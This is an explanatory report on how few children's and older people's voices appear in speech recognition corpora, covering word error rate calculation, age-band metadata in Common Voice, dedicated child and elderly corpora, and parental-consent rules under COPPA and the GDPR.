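# Children and older speakers in speech data: missing voices, broad age bands and recognition accuracy

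## What is speech recognition, and how is its accuracy measured?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It captions videos, takes dictation, drafts doctors' notes and passes spoken requests to phone assistants and chatbots. ASR systems learn to do this from recordings of people talking. Most of those people are adults of working age, as Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to Basics*, a test of seven widely used systems. Children have higher voices than adults, a less regular rhythm and more hesitations. Old age can make a voice quieter, breathier, hoarser and slower. How well a system recognises the speech of children and older people therefore depends on how much of their speech it learned from. Measuring that accuracy depends on how the collectors of the recordings noted speakers' ages and how researchers count errors.

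### How a recogniser learns

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines speech recognition as mapping a sound wave to the string of words the speaker said. Developers fit a neural network to a very large number of audio clips paired with transcripts, rather than writing rules for what each word sounds like.

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an example of a speech recogniser. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how its developers gathered 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and cut it into 30-second segments. For every hundredth of a second, a program measures how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency channels. One half of Whisper's neural network, the encoder, converts these measurements into an internal representation. The other half,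 the decoder, predicts the text piece by piece from that representation and the text so far. During training the developers already have a transcript, so after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (1.55 billion numbers in the largest version) to make that transcript more probable.

A trained speech recognition network reproduces the patterns in its training recordings and transcripts, whether or not they are useful. Early Whisper models inserted speakers' names, nearly always the wrong ones, because many transcripts on the internet name the person talking.

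A speech recogniser does best on speech that resembles its training data. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) write in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* that performance in everyday use depends heavily on how closely new audio matches the sound of the training recordings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of children, whose speech can be quite difficult for a system trained only on adults to recognise.

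Developers have mostly responded by making the training data larger and more varied. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), an overview of the field, attributes Whisper's robustness to noise, accents and speaking styles to the size and variety of its training data. But overall variety doesn't guarantee that any one group is well represented. OpenAI released Whisper's models but not the training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 680,000 hours come from six-year-olds or eighty-year-olds.

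### Training sets, test sets and fine-tuning

A speech corpus is a collection of recordings with transcripts. Its makers usually divide it into a training set, which developers use to fit a system, and a test set, which they hold back to measure the system's accuracy. Both sets come from the same source, with the same sort of speakers, texts and microphones, so the test is easier than one that uses speech from elsewhere.

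LibriSpeech, a corpus of volunteers reading out-of-copyright books aloud, is the usual example. Between 2015 and 2022 the best error rate on its "clean" test set fell from 5.3% to 1.4%, while people doing the same task had an error rate of 5.8%. But Radford and colleagues found that systems trained on LibriSpeech, even those that match a human on it, make roughly twice as many errors as a human on other datasets. The clean test set is also limited to speakers whom an older recogniser already transcribed fairly well. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the corpus makers ran that recogniser over all the speakers and put those with the lower error rates in the clean half.

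Zero-shot testing removes some of this advantage, because the tester runs a released system on a test set without using any of the matching training data. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of recordings of one kind, such as Dutch children reading aloud. This needs far less speech than building a system from scratch. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite 10,000 hours of checked speech per language as Mozilla's ideal for a production system, and other work suggesting that under 20 hours of fine-tuning in a new language can cut errors significantly.

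Accuracy gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to other recordings. Radford and colleagues cite an image-recognition model whose accuracy rose 9.2% on the collection used to fine-tune it but did not improve, on average, on seven others. A recogniser tuned on one set of child recordings may likewise have adapted to that set's microphones and sentences as much as to children's voices. The only way to find out is to test it on other children in other recordings.

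### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the system's output with a person's transcript so that the two differ as little as possible, and counts substitutions (S, a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (D, a spoken word that is missing) and insertions (I, a word that nobody said). If the speaker said N words, then:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

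Suppose a child says "my rabbit ate all of the carrots in the garden", and the system returns "my rabbit hate all the carrots in the big garden".

| Child | my | rabbit | ate | all | of | the | carrots | in | the | – | garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | my | rabbit | hate | all | – | the | carrots | in | the | big | garden |

"Hate" is a substitution, the missing "of" is a deletion, and "big" is an insertion. The child spoke ten words, so these three errors give a WER of 3/10, or 30%.

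For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead of words. The character error rate (CER) uses the WER formula, with characters replacing words in both the error count and the total. The rabbit sentence has 6 errors in 37 letters, ignoring spaces, for a CER of about 16%. That is roughly half the WER for the same output, so comparing a Mandarin CER with an English WER doesn't show that a system works better for one group of children.

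Because N counts only the words spoken, insertions can push the error rate above 100%. Tay and colleagues report a clip in which someone says "Yeah" and the system returns a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio files. With one substitution and fifteen insertions for a single spoken word, the error rate is 1,600%.

WER also gives every error the same weight. In another of their examples, a child says "he was searching for him everywhere" and the output reads "they were shouting for him everywhere". Three of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 50%, the same as it would be for three slips that left the story intact. A single wrong word can do more harm than three such slips, as when "no I can" becomes "no I can't". *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison that covered 86 models and 12 datasets by March 2026, also assumes that WER alone is not enough.

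WER counts some formatting differences as errors, such as a contraction written as two words in the human transcript and as one in the output. Researchers therefore normalise both texts, rewriting them in a common style, before scoring. The choice of rules can change the result a great deal. In *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025), Whisper's largest model has a WER of 68.5% on cockpit recordings when scored on raw text and 52.1% after a set of English clean-up rules is applied. Radford and colleagues found that normalisation reduced WER by up to half on some datasets, and warned that their rules might favour Whisper's style. The human transcript can also be wrong. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite an analysis of German speech recognition in which more than 15% of errors were traced to flawed reference transcripts.

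Some speakers' words never reach the transcript. Software that decides who is talking, and when they have finished, relies on pause lengths typical of adult conversation, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of over 400 studies. The software can cut off someone who pauses to think, or drop a child's turn. Accuracy tests that use pre-cut clips don't detect either problem.

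### Read and spontaneous speech

Read speech is speech that people read aloud from a text. In spontaneous speech they make up the words as they go, in a monologue or a conversation, and recognition is much less accurate. The seven systems that Tay and colleagues tested averaged a WER of 4.1% on English sentences read aloud and 19.9% on English conversation. Jurafsky and Martin give rough WERs, from around 2023 and 2024, of 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, 11% for calls between family members and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones. They suspect that people simplify their speech and talk more slowly and clearly when they read without an audience or talk to a machine.

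When a study compares age groups on different tasks, such as four-year-olds chatting about a picture and adults reading sentences, some of the gap in their error rates comes from the task, and the rates alone cannot show how much.

### Averaging over words or over speakers

A test set holds many speakers, and researchers have more than one way of reducing them to a single number. The pooled error rate adds up everyone's errors and divides by everyone's words. The per-speaker average works out each person's error rate first and then averages the people. For K speakers, where speaker k says N_k words and the system makes e_k errors on them:

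Pooled WER = (e_1 + … + e_K) / (N_1 + … + N_K)

Per-speaker WER = (e_1/N_1 + … + e_K/N_K) / K

An invented group of three children shows how far apart the two can be.

| Speaker | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-year-old | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Five-year-old | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Another five-year-old | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The system makes 85 errors in the group's 1,000 words, a pooled word error rate (WER) of 8.5%. Averaging the speakers' individual WERs instead gives 28.3%. The pooled rate is the share of words in this corpus that the system gets wrong, and here it mostly reflects one twelve-year-old's results. The per-speaker average is closer to what a child picked from the group can expect.

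Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, insist that comparisons between groups of people start with each speaker's mean WER, then average those means across speakers. One reason is the imbalance in the table above. The other is that a system that mishears a child once will probably mishear that child again, so a hundred recordings of one child are far from a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Researchers who ignore this can underestimate the uncertainty and draw wrong conclusions, as *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) also warns. Herron and colleagues calculate that, with typical values, detecting a ten-point difference in WER takes about 35 speakers in each group, and recording each speaker for longer does little to lower that number.

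The per-speaker average also has a weakness, because a child who says ten words has a very noisy error rate but counts as much as everyone else. Researchers differ in which measure they report. Tay and colleagues, for example, report error rates over the whole corpus.

Researchers also report gaps between groups in different ways. Some give the difference in percentage points, while *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) divides the worst group's WER by the best group's. If two groups have error rates of 1% and 2%, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is two.

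### Speaker metadata and the age band

Comparing recognition accuracy across ages requires a record of each speaker's age. Speaker metadata are the facts a corpus records about each speaker, such as age, gender and first language, and speakers often supply them themselves. Among the corpora in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, the LibriSpeech test recordings have no ages, while the test portion of Common Voice, a corpus of volunteers reading sentences online, has self-reported ages in five bands.

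An age band is a range of ages that shares one label, such as "twenties" or "46 to 65". If a corpus keeps only the band, no later analysis can separate a speaker of 46 from one of 65. Descriptive labels such as "older adults" are even less precise. Tay and colleagues tested "older adults" in both English and Chinese, but the English group included anyone aged 50 or more, while the Chinese group came from a corpus of "super-aged seniors".

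### The claim about missing ages

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, searched three data-sharing websites for the word "speech" to prepare a questionnaire that would help people document speech datasets. They found 432 entries and kept 220 after removing duplicates and misfiled items. They then studied 100 of these, chosen at random, more closely, noting among other things whether each included different ages, and how. Their one-sentence conclusion about age is that datasets "may aggregate age into coarse groups", so some ages, such as young children, remain "systematically under-represented".

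Broad age labels are unlikely to cause the shortage, although that is the sentence's literal meaning. An "under 18" label doesn't prevent anyone from recording four-year-olds, but it can keep people from noticing that none were recorded. The evidence differs for each part of the sentence and for the separate argument about accuracy that follows it, so they are better considered separately.

The review's sentence on the shortage of speech data mentions young children but not older people. Its source for the shortage is a 2018 paper by Yeung and Alwan on how hard kindergarten speech is to recognise, which is about accuracy rather than the amount of speech available. By the review's own count, fewer than 10% of the datasets were balanced by gender and age, but an unbalanced dataset can still contain plenty of children's speech. The search also covered only datasets listed on public sites, so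 it left out private collections like Whisper's.

The phrase "may aggregate" is cautious, and the sentence leaves out how many datasets use coarse age bands and how wide those bands are.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that a model trained on a narrow range of voices will be less accurate on voices that differ acoustically from them. They cite studies that found lower accuracy for people with speech impairments and for groups defined by gender together with race, region or accented background noise. They cite no such finding for age, so for children and older people the argument rests on a general principle and needs measurements by age to support it. A shortage of recordings is weak evidence of lower accuracy by itself, because a system may still recognize a group's speech well if their voices are similar enough to those in its training data.

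## How much speech from children and older people do speech corpora contain?

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of 220 datasets were balanced by gender and age, but this is only a rough guide to how much speech the datasets contain from each age group. The figure covers gender and age together, so a dataset with an even spread of ages but mostly male voices would presumably not count as balanced. Balance is also the wrong test for some datasets, and the reviewers note that requiring it everywhere would penalise people who record under-represented groups. The number of hours and speakers at each age would be a better measure, but few large corpora publish enough to work that out.

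### Common Voice English

Common Voice is one of the few speech corpora that report speakers' ages, which Mozilla collects from volunteers and publishes by decade. According to Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the English release of March 2026 holds 2,574,404 clips, or 3,766 hours, from 99,724 speakers. Other open collections are larger, including Catalan in the same release, for which Mozilla reports 3,891 hours, and the People's Speech corpus, which has roughly 30,000. The percentages below leave out clips whose speaker gave no age.

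| Age label | Clips | Share of age-labelled clips | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 151,017 | 9.1% | 3,237 |
| Twenties | 639,952 | 38.6% | 11,493 |
| Thirties | 357,223 | 21.6% | 5,348 |
| Forties | 240,317 | 14.5% | 2,631 |
| Fifties | 133,561 | 8.1% | 1,584 |
| Sixties | 114,052 | 6.9% | 910 |
| Seventies | 17,522 | 1.1% | 365 |
| Eighties | 2,427 | 0.15% | 55 |
| Nineties | 305 | 0.02% | 11 |
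| No age given | 918,028 | – | 76,628 |

People in their twenties and thirties supplied 60% of the labelled clips. People aged 70 and over supplied 1.2%, or about one clip for every 32 from people in their twenties. At the average clip length of 5.3 seconds, the clips from people aged 70 and over total about 30 hours.

Older volunteers' clips may be a little longer. In *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) drew 7,480 clips by speakers aged 70 and over from the English part of an earlier release (version 18). Those clips averaged 6.2 seconds. At that length the total would be 35 hours. Of the speakers in that subset, 77% were male, so older women are even scarcer. The 66 speakers in their eighties and nineties recorded between four and five hours in total.

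The youngest age label is "teens", so the table can't show whether any young children took part.

Shares of clips and shares of speakers give different pictures. Volunteers in their sixties recorded about 125 clips each on average, against 56 for those in their twenties. They account for 6.9% of the labelled clips but only about 4% of the speakers with a known age, so the clip count overstates how many different older voices the corpus holds. (The speaker column adds up to 25,634, while Mozilla counts 23,096 speakers with an age. The surplus is probably people who recorded under two labels, for instance before and after a thirtieth birthday.)

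The age make-up of Common Voice's English clips is barely changing. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, the English datasheet from September 2025, has nearly the same rounded figures: 25% of all clips come from speakers in their twenties, 6% from teenagers, 4% from people in their sixties and 1% from people in their seventies, while 36% have no age recorded. It has no row for the eighties or nineties, presumably because their shares round to zero. English gained only about 33,000 clips between the two versions. Version 26 followed in June 2026. Mozilla's *Release live* announcement reports 598 new hours across all languages and does not list English among the fastest-growing datasets.

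All of this is read speech. Mozilla's separate English collection of unscripted answers, *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026), has 18 hours from 596 speakers of all ages.

### A representation ratio

Whether 1.2% is a small share depends on how many people of that age there are. A representation ratio makes the comparison explicit:

representation ratio = group's share of age-labelled clips / group's share of the population

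A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the corpus equals its share of the population, and a ratio of 0.5 means that its share of the corpus is half its share of the population.

The US Census Bureau estimated that people aged 65 and over made up 18.0% of the American population in 2024. Their share of the age-labelled clips in Common Voice is less than half that. The exact share is unknown because the corpus uses one label for everyone in their sixties. If all the speakers labelled "sixties" were at least 65, people of 65 and over supplied 8.1% of the labelled clips, and the ratio of their clip share to their population share is 0.45. If all of those speakers were under 65, only the 1.2% from people in their seventies and older counts, and the ratio is 0.07. An even split of the sixties clips gives 0.26.

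The ratio for people under 18, who were 21.5% of the US population in 2024, is also an estimate. It would be 0.42 if every "teens" clip came from someone under 18, which is unlikely. Most of those clips probably come from older teenagers, so the ratio for children of primary-school age must be far lower, and may be zero.

The ratio also depends on which population is used for comparison. Common Voice English has volunteers from many countries. Clips labelled with a US accent make up 22% of the total, England 8%, and India and its neighbours 6%. The United Nations puts about 10% of the world's people at 65 or over, which gives a ratio between 0.1 and 0.8. The US figure better matches the largest accent group, but neither figure describes exactly the population that Common Voice draws on.

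A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a corpus has enough speech from a group. People over 85 are a small part of any population, so a corpus that matched their share exactly might still include too few of them to train or test a recogniser. The ratio is useful for showing who is missing, but the hours of speech and number of speakers are better for judging whether there is enough data.

### The clips with no age

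Age labels are missing for 35.7% of the clips and 76.8% of the speakers. The ratios above exclude these clips and speakers, which amounts to assuming that the unlabelled speakers have the same mix of ages as the labelled ones.

The datasheet does not give enough information to check that assumption. Volunteers who gave no age recorded about 12 clips each, compared with about 72 for those who gave one. The unlabelled group is therefore mostly people who tried the site briefly, and their ages may also differ from those of the labelled group. The share of all clips recorded by people aged 70 and over could be as low as 0.8%, if none of the unlabelled clips are theirs, or as high as 36%, if all of them are.

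Less extreme guesses change the result much less. If people of 70 and over recorded 5% of the unlabelled clips, about four times their share of the labelled ones, their share of the whole corpus would be 2.6%. For people of 65 and over to match their 18% share of the US population, they would need to have recorded at least 36% of the unlabelled clips, even if everyone in the sixties band were 65 or older. That seems very unlikely for a website whose labelled volunteers are mostly in their twenties and thirties. The missing labels make the ratio imprecise, but the unlabelled clips probably don't include a large number of older speakers.

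The percentages in Mozilla's datasheet are shares of all clips, including those without an age label, but they are often misread as shares of speakers with a known age. Clips labelled as coming from speakers in their sixties make up 4.4% of all clips and 6.9% of those with an age label.

### Pashto and Swiss German

A speech corpus can grow without adding many older speakers, as the Pashto part of Common Voice shows. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that it grew from 1.5 hours in mid-2023 to 2,769 hours in December 2025. Speakers in their twenties and thirties supplied 79% of the clips. Those aged 60 and over supplied less than 0.1%, which at the average clip length is under three hours of speech for a language with more than 60 million speakers. A few volunteers did most of the recording, so the ages in the data are largely the ages of those few people.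 The Gini coefficient for contributions was 0.941, on a scale from 0 (everyone contributes equally) to nearly 1 (one person contributes everything).

Common Voice relies on volunteers, but paid recruitment can also leave gaps in age coverage. For *STT4SG-350*, Plüss, Deriu and colleagues (2023) recruited 316 people to record 343 hours of Swiss German, using a crowdsourcing platform, universities, high schools, newspaper advertisements and a job site for seniors. Their form offered age groups up to "over 89", but nobody over 79 took part, and both teenagers and people in their seventies were under-represented. The abstract describes the corpus as including "speakers of all ages". According to the more accurate limitations section, models trained on the corpus may do worse for children and people above seventy because of the lack of training data.

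### Corpora of children's speech

Researchers who need children's speech mostly use corpora made for the purpose. *ChildMandarin* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists these corpora alongside its own, and the table below combines that list with counts from more recent papers. A dash marks a missing speaker count.

| Corpus | Language | Ages | Children | Hours | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
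| MyST | English | 8–10 | 1,371 | 393–470, of which 230–240 transcribed | Conversation with a virtual science tutor |
| CSLU (OGI) Kids | English | 5–16 | about 1,100 | 70 and 31 | Read, and spontaneous |
| CMU Kids | English | 6–11 | 76 | 9 | Read |
| CHILDES-Aligned | English | 6 months–14 | – | 413, of which 283 prepared for ASR | Sessions from 50 research corpora |
| ChildMandarin | Mandarin | 3–5 | 397 | 41 | Conversation |
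| SingaKids | Mandarin | 7–12 | 255 | 75 | Read |
| JASMIN-CGN (children's part) | Dutch | 7–16 | – | about 64 | – |

The transcribed part of the My Science Tutor (MyST) corpus is much smaller than the whole. Zhou and colleagues list the corpus at 393 hours, and Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, list it at 470. *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (2025) reports that about 230 hours are transcribed. It calls MyST the largest known dataset of American English curated for children and puts it at 130 times smaller than People's Speech. *Comparing Unsupervised and Supervised Semantic Speech Tokens* (2025) starts from 240 transcribed hours and keeps 179.

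In the last cut, researchers cleaned the data by running Whisper over MyST and discarding every utterance with a word error rate above 50%, along with very short and very long ones. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) applies the same 50% threshold and also ends up with 179 hours. The filter removes bad transcripts, but it must also remove some children's speech that Whisper could hardly transcribe. As with the "clean" half of LibriSpeech, the remaining speech is easier to recognise than the original recordings as a whole, so tests on it will tend to overstate the recogniser's accuracy.

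CSLU Kids has the most even spread of ages in the table, with about 100 children in each grade from kindergarten to grade 10. It contains 101 hours of recordings, an average of roughly nine per grade. Singh and colleagues report that the read recordings from grades 6 to 10 consist mainly of single words. They kept only the recordings tagged as clean, which reduced the read speech from 70 hours to 42.

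ChildMandarin covers ages three to five, which most of the other corpora miss. The children talked about everyday subjects into a smartphone, in quiet rooms, with a parent beside them. There are fewer speakers at each younger age, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of recruiting small children. About a third of the 397 children came from one province, Shanxi. Going by Herron and colleagues' calculation of about 35 speakers per group, the 41 speakers in the test set are enough to compare three-to-five-year-olds with another age group, but too few to compare three-year-olds with five-year-olds.

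The newest source of English child speech is *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026), which draws on 50 corpora from CHILDES, an archive where researchers who study language learning share recordings of children. It matches the existing transcripts to the audio, producing about 500,000 short clips. The version meant for ASR has 283 hours, more transcribed speech than MyST. The children are between six months and fourteen years old, but that range doesn't show how many of the hours come from, say, four-year-olds.

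### Corpora of older people's speech

Much more speech from older people exists than Common Voice would suggest, but it covers only a few languages, and the corpora often count people as old from a fairly young age. Most of the figures below come from *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which surveys earlier corpora before presenting a new one. The VOTE400 figures come from *VOTE400(Voide Of The Elderly 400 Hours)* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2021).

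| Corpus | Language | Ages | Speakers | Hours | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeniorTalk | Mandarin | 75–85 | 202 | 56 | Conversation |
| VOTE400 | Korean | 65 and over | 1,170 and 104 | 300 and 100 | Conversation, and read |
| AISHELL-ASR0060 | Mandarin | 55 and over | 503 | 793 | Read |
| Carolinas Conversations Collection | English | 65 and over | over 600 | over 800 | Interview |
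| S-JNAS, 2020 extension | Japanese | 65–99 | 221 | 32 | Read |
| EARS | Japanese | 70–99 | 123 | 13 | Read |

The two largest corpora of older speakers are larger than any child corpus in the previous table. The Carolinas collection consists of interviews with people who have chronic illnesses, so its speakers are not typical of everyone over 65. AISHELL-ASR0060 includes speakers from age 55, when many people still work, and Chen and colleagues criticise it for this. Researchers have 793 hours of elderly Mandarin speech if they count this corpus, but only the 56 hours in SeniorTalk if they require speakers to be 75 or over.

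Jang and colleagues describe VOTE400 as speech from people aged 65 or over in the abstract, but from people over 75 in the summary. The first description is safer, because about a fifth of the conversation speakers are under 75 if their ages roughly follow a bell curve (their average age is 79.5, with a standard deviation of 5.4). Women outnumber men by 984 to 186.

For VOTE400, social workers recorded 873 hours of visits to 3,381 older people living alone, but the team released only 300 hours, from 1,170 of them. They removed conversations with sensitive personal details, and then speech that listeners couldn't understand because of noise or imprecise pronunciation. The second step makes the transcripts more reliable, but it also excludes some of the speakers a recogniser would struggle with most.

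### The ages with least speech

Corpora of children under five usually include too few children. Zhou and colleagues list the Providence corpus, with 363 hours of English from just six children aged one to three, and a Mandarin corpus with 22 hours of a single child. Another Mandarin collection, CASS CHILD, has 631 hours from 23 children aged one to four, but only about 80 hours have transcripts and none of it is publicly available. Recordings like these suit studies of how one child learns to talk, but training a speech recogniser requires many voices, and testing it requires dozens of speakers. The main exceptions are ChildMandarin and the youngest part of CHILDES-Aligned, which together cover two languages.

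Speech corpora contain few speakers over 85 and few hours of their speech. SeniorTalk stops at 85. Two Japanese corpora include speakers up to 99, but they are small, and an age range doesn't show how many speakers are near the top of it. The original S-JNAS corpus, for example, spans 60 to 90, but its average speaker age is 67.6, according to Chen and colleagues. In English, Common Voice has 66 speakers in their eighties and nineties, some of whom are under 85. VOTE400 is probably the best source. Again assuming that ages follow a bell curve, about 15% of its conversation speakers, or roughly 180 people, are over 85. Its file names include each speaker's age, so a researcher with the recordings could count them exactly.

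### Corpora and systems with no ages

Researchers can't measure how much speech comes from children and older people in some widely used corpora, including the LibriSpeech test recordings. MyST includes only children in grades 3 to 5, but Singh and colleagues could not break down results on it by age because the corpus doesn't list individual children's age or gender.

Public corpora are only a weak guide to the speech that developers of commercial systems used. OpenAI may not know the ages of the speakers in Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio, since audio from the internet rarely comes with the speaker's age. Even if only 0.1% of it were children's speech, that would be 680 hours, more than the transcribed part of MyST and the ASR version of CHILDES-Aligned combined.

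## Why is so little speech from children and older people collected?

A parent must agree before a child can be recorded, and transcribing children's speech takes slow, careful listening. Older adults rarely need anyone else's permission, but few take part. This seems to be mostly because of how collectors find speakers, though there is less evidence about older people than about children.

### Parental consent in the United States

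The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces through a regulation. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* defines a child as anyone under 13 and classifies an audio file containing a child's voice as personal information. A company that collects such a file online must first notify a parent and get consent, using a method that makes it likely that the person agreeing is the parent.

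The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tightened the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Voiceprints now count as personal information. Companies also need separate parental consent before they pass a child's data to another company, unless the transfer is integral to the service. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which gives the reasons for the changes, states that transfers for training AI are not integral. So if the maker of a reading app wants to give its recordings to a speech recognition company to train its models, parents have to agree to the recording and, separately, to the transfer. They can refuse the transfer and still let the child use the app.

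Under the COPPA Rule's exception for voice recordings, a company may record a child without a parent's consent to answer the child's request, if it collects no other personal information, uses the audio for nothing else, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately afterwards. The FTC first took this position in its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017) and wrote it into the rule in 2025. A seven-year-old can therefore use voice search without a parent's consent, but the company can't keep the recording to train its recogniser.

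Many parents also drop out when asked for consent. An organisation that certifies companies' compliance told the FTC that at most 11% of parents who are offered the option of proving who they are with a card payment use it, even if they know they will get the money back. The share who consent by any method may be higher. The 2025 rule no longer requires a charge, and the FTC expects more parents to use the card option as a result.

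Publishing the recordings makes parental consent even harder to obtain. A company may get consent through an exchange of emails or text messages only if it doesn't disclose the child's data, and publishing the data counts as disclosure. For an open corpus, it would need a stricter method, such as a signed form, a staffed phone line or a check of the parent's identity document. The rule also forbids companies to keep children's data indefinitely and lets parents have it deleted. These requirements are hard to meet for speech corpora, because researchers reuse them for many years and publishers can't recall downloaded copies.

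COPPA explains only part of the shortage. It covers commercial online services, so it doesn't apply to a university team recording pupils in a classroom. It also exempts many non-profit organisations and doesn't cover people aged 13 to 17. It most affects the makers of voice assistants, games and learning apps, who could probably collect more children's speech than anyone else.

### Parental consent in the European Union

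The equivalent European rule is Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires an online service that relies on consent to get a parent's authorisation for anyone under 16, and to make reasonable efforts to verify it (GDPR.eu, *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services*). Member states may lower the age limit, but not below 13. A website that collects speech across Europe must therefore handle several age limits.

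National rules have also differed on whose consent counts. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Consent to use data on children*, written before the GDPR took effect, children could consent from 14 in Bulgaria and Spain and from 16 in Hungary and the Netherlands, while twelve other countries, including France and Italy, required consent only from the parents. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has announced guidelines on children's data. In *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children's data*, the CADE Project expects them to cover consent.

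### Common Voice's age limit

Common Voice sets its age limit higher than either law does. Its terms, which a contributor quotes in the forum post *Collecting Children's Voices*, make it "open to anyone over the age of 19". Anyone aged 19 or under needs the consent of a parent or guardian, who must also supervise the recording.

Around 2020, Common Voice staff wrote in *Building a training data-set of kids voices* (2018), a thread on Mozilla's forum, that they had no formal process for collecting parental consent, that their legal team didn't want to take risks, and that building a process was not on that year's roadmap. One of them doubted that the team could handle "hundreds of consents". Zhou and colleagues recorded 397 children for ChildMandarin, each with a parent present, so hundreds of consents are manageable for a project devoted to children's speech, which was a side issue for Common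 Voice.

Staff also wrote that they were not collecting voices from people under 19, but contributors pointed out that the published data already included some. The English release of March 2026 still has clips labelled "teens". The limit seems to have discouraged young people without keeping them out, and the release doesn't show which of them had their parents' consent. One volunteer checking clips heard an adult reading, then five sentences from a child, then the adult again, so some children's speech is probably in the corpus labelled with an adult's age.

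Neither American nor European consent law requires excluding 17- and 18-year-olds. Contributors noted that the age of majority differs between countries, and a single high minimum age is presumably easier to apply worldwide. But it also excludes some adults, and one contributor who was planning to record university students objected that the rule would leave out a large share of them.

### How collectors find speakers

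*Common Voice* (2019), the paper that introduced the corpus, explains that the project crowdsources both recording and checking to reach a large scale. Its volunteers are therefore people who hear about the website and feel comfortable using it. In Common Voice English, volunteers in their seventies recorded about 48 clips each, nearly as many as those in their twenties, so the shortage of older voices there comes almost entirely from how few older people join.

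Paid recording is usually limited to adults because speakers have to accept a contract. The Mozilla Foundation's *Care about voice technology supporting the languages and accents of Mexico?* (2022) advertised a contest that was also open only to people who had reached the age of majority, and anyone supplying a dataset to Mozilla's newer data-sharing site must be at least 18. Paying speakers doesn't guarantee that older people take part. The Swiss German corpus, for example, includes nobody over 79.

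Audio from online video has no minimum age for speakers, but young children and people in their eighties are presumably the main speakers less often than working-age adults. The speakers haven't necessarily agreed to this use of their voices, and Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues criticise the lack of ethical oversight of speech that developers gather from the web.

### The cost of transcription

Researchers have recorded far more child speech than they have transcribed, as with MyST and CASS CHILD.

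Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, looked for a way to reduce this work for Dutch, using two sets of recordings. Those from the JASMIN corpus are of native speakers aged 7 to 11 reading mostly whole sentences in quiet conditions. Those from DART, a reading tutor, are of third-graders reading mostly single words, with background noise and microphones of varying quality.

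Annotators sometimes disagreed even about single words. Two people independently annotated each of the 2,343 DART recordings. Both heard a reading mistake in 45.4% of them and at least one did in 53.9%, so they disagreed on about 200 recordings, or one in twelve.

Automatic transcription worked well only on the quiet recordings. The researchers fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on about eight hours of JASMIN speech. Its word error rate was 5.5% on other JASMIN recordings but 70.4% on DART, even after the researchers removed noisy or disputed clips from DART. A person would have to redo most of the DART transcripts.

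They then tried a more modest approach. Since the children were reading a known text, a program can compare the recogniser's output with that text and accept the recording if they match exactly. A match suggests that the child read the text correctly and the recogniser transcribed it correctly, so nobody needs to listen to the recording. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned medium model on all the DART recordings and on the JASMIN recordings that the researchers set aside for testing.

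| | JASMIN | DART |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1,550 | 2,343 |
| Read correctly, according to annotators | 720 | 1,280 |
| Accepted automatically | 651 (42.0%) | 424 (18.1%) |
| Accepted, and in fact correct | 640 (98.3%) | 421 (99.3%) |
| Left for people to transcribe | 899 | 1,919 |

When a recording was accepted if the output of any of three fine-tuned models matched the text, the share of recordings accepted rose to roughly 46% for JASMIN and 25% for DART, with slightly more mistakes among the accepted recordings.

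The JASMIN figures probably overstate how well the method works. Lathouwers and colleagues divided the recordings at random rather than by child, so the model may have trained on other recordings of the children it was tested on. DART is a better test of how the method would work on a new collection, and on DART the method leaves 82% of the recordings to people. The DART accuracy figure also depends on a lenient standard, which counted a recording as correct unless both annotators heard a mistake.

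The method needs a text that the speaker was reading, so it can't help with the scarcest speech. Three- and four-year-olds can't read, and conversation has no script to compare with the recording. The method also accepts the recordings that are easiest to recognise. A corpus made only of these would leave out stumbles, half-finished words and the voices that recognisers transcribe least accurately, much as the "clean" half of LibriSpeech does for adults. The method can reduce the work of transcription, but people still need to transcribe the remaining recordings.

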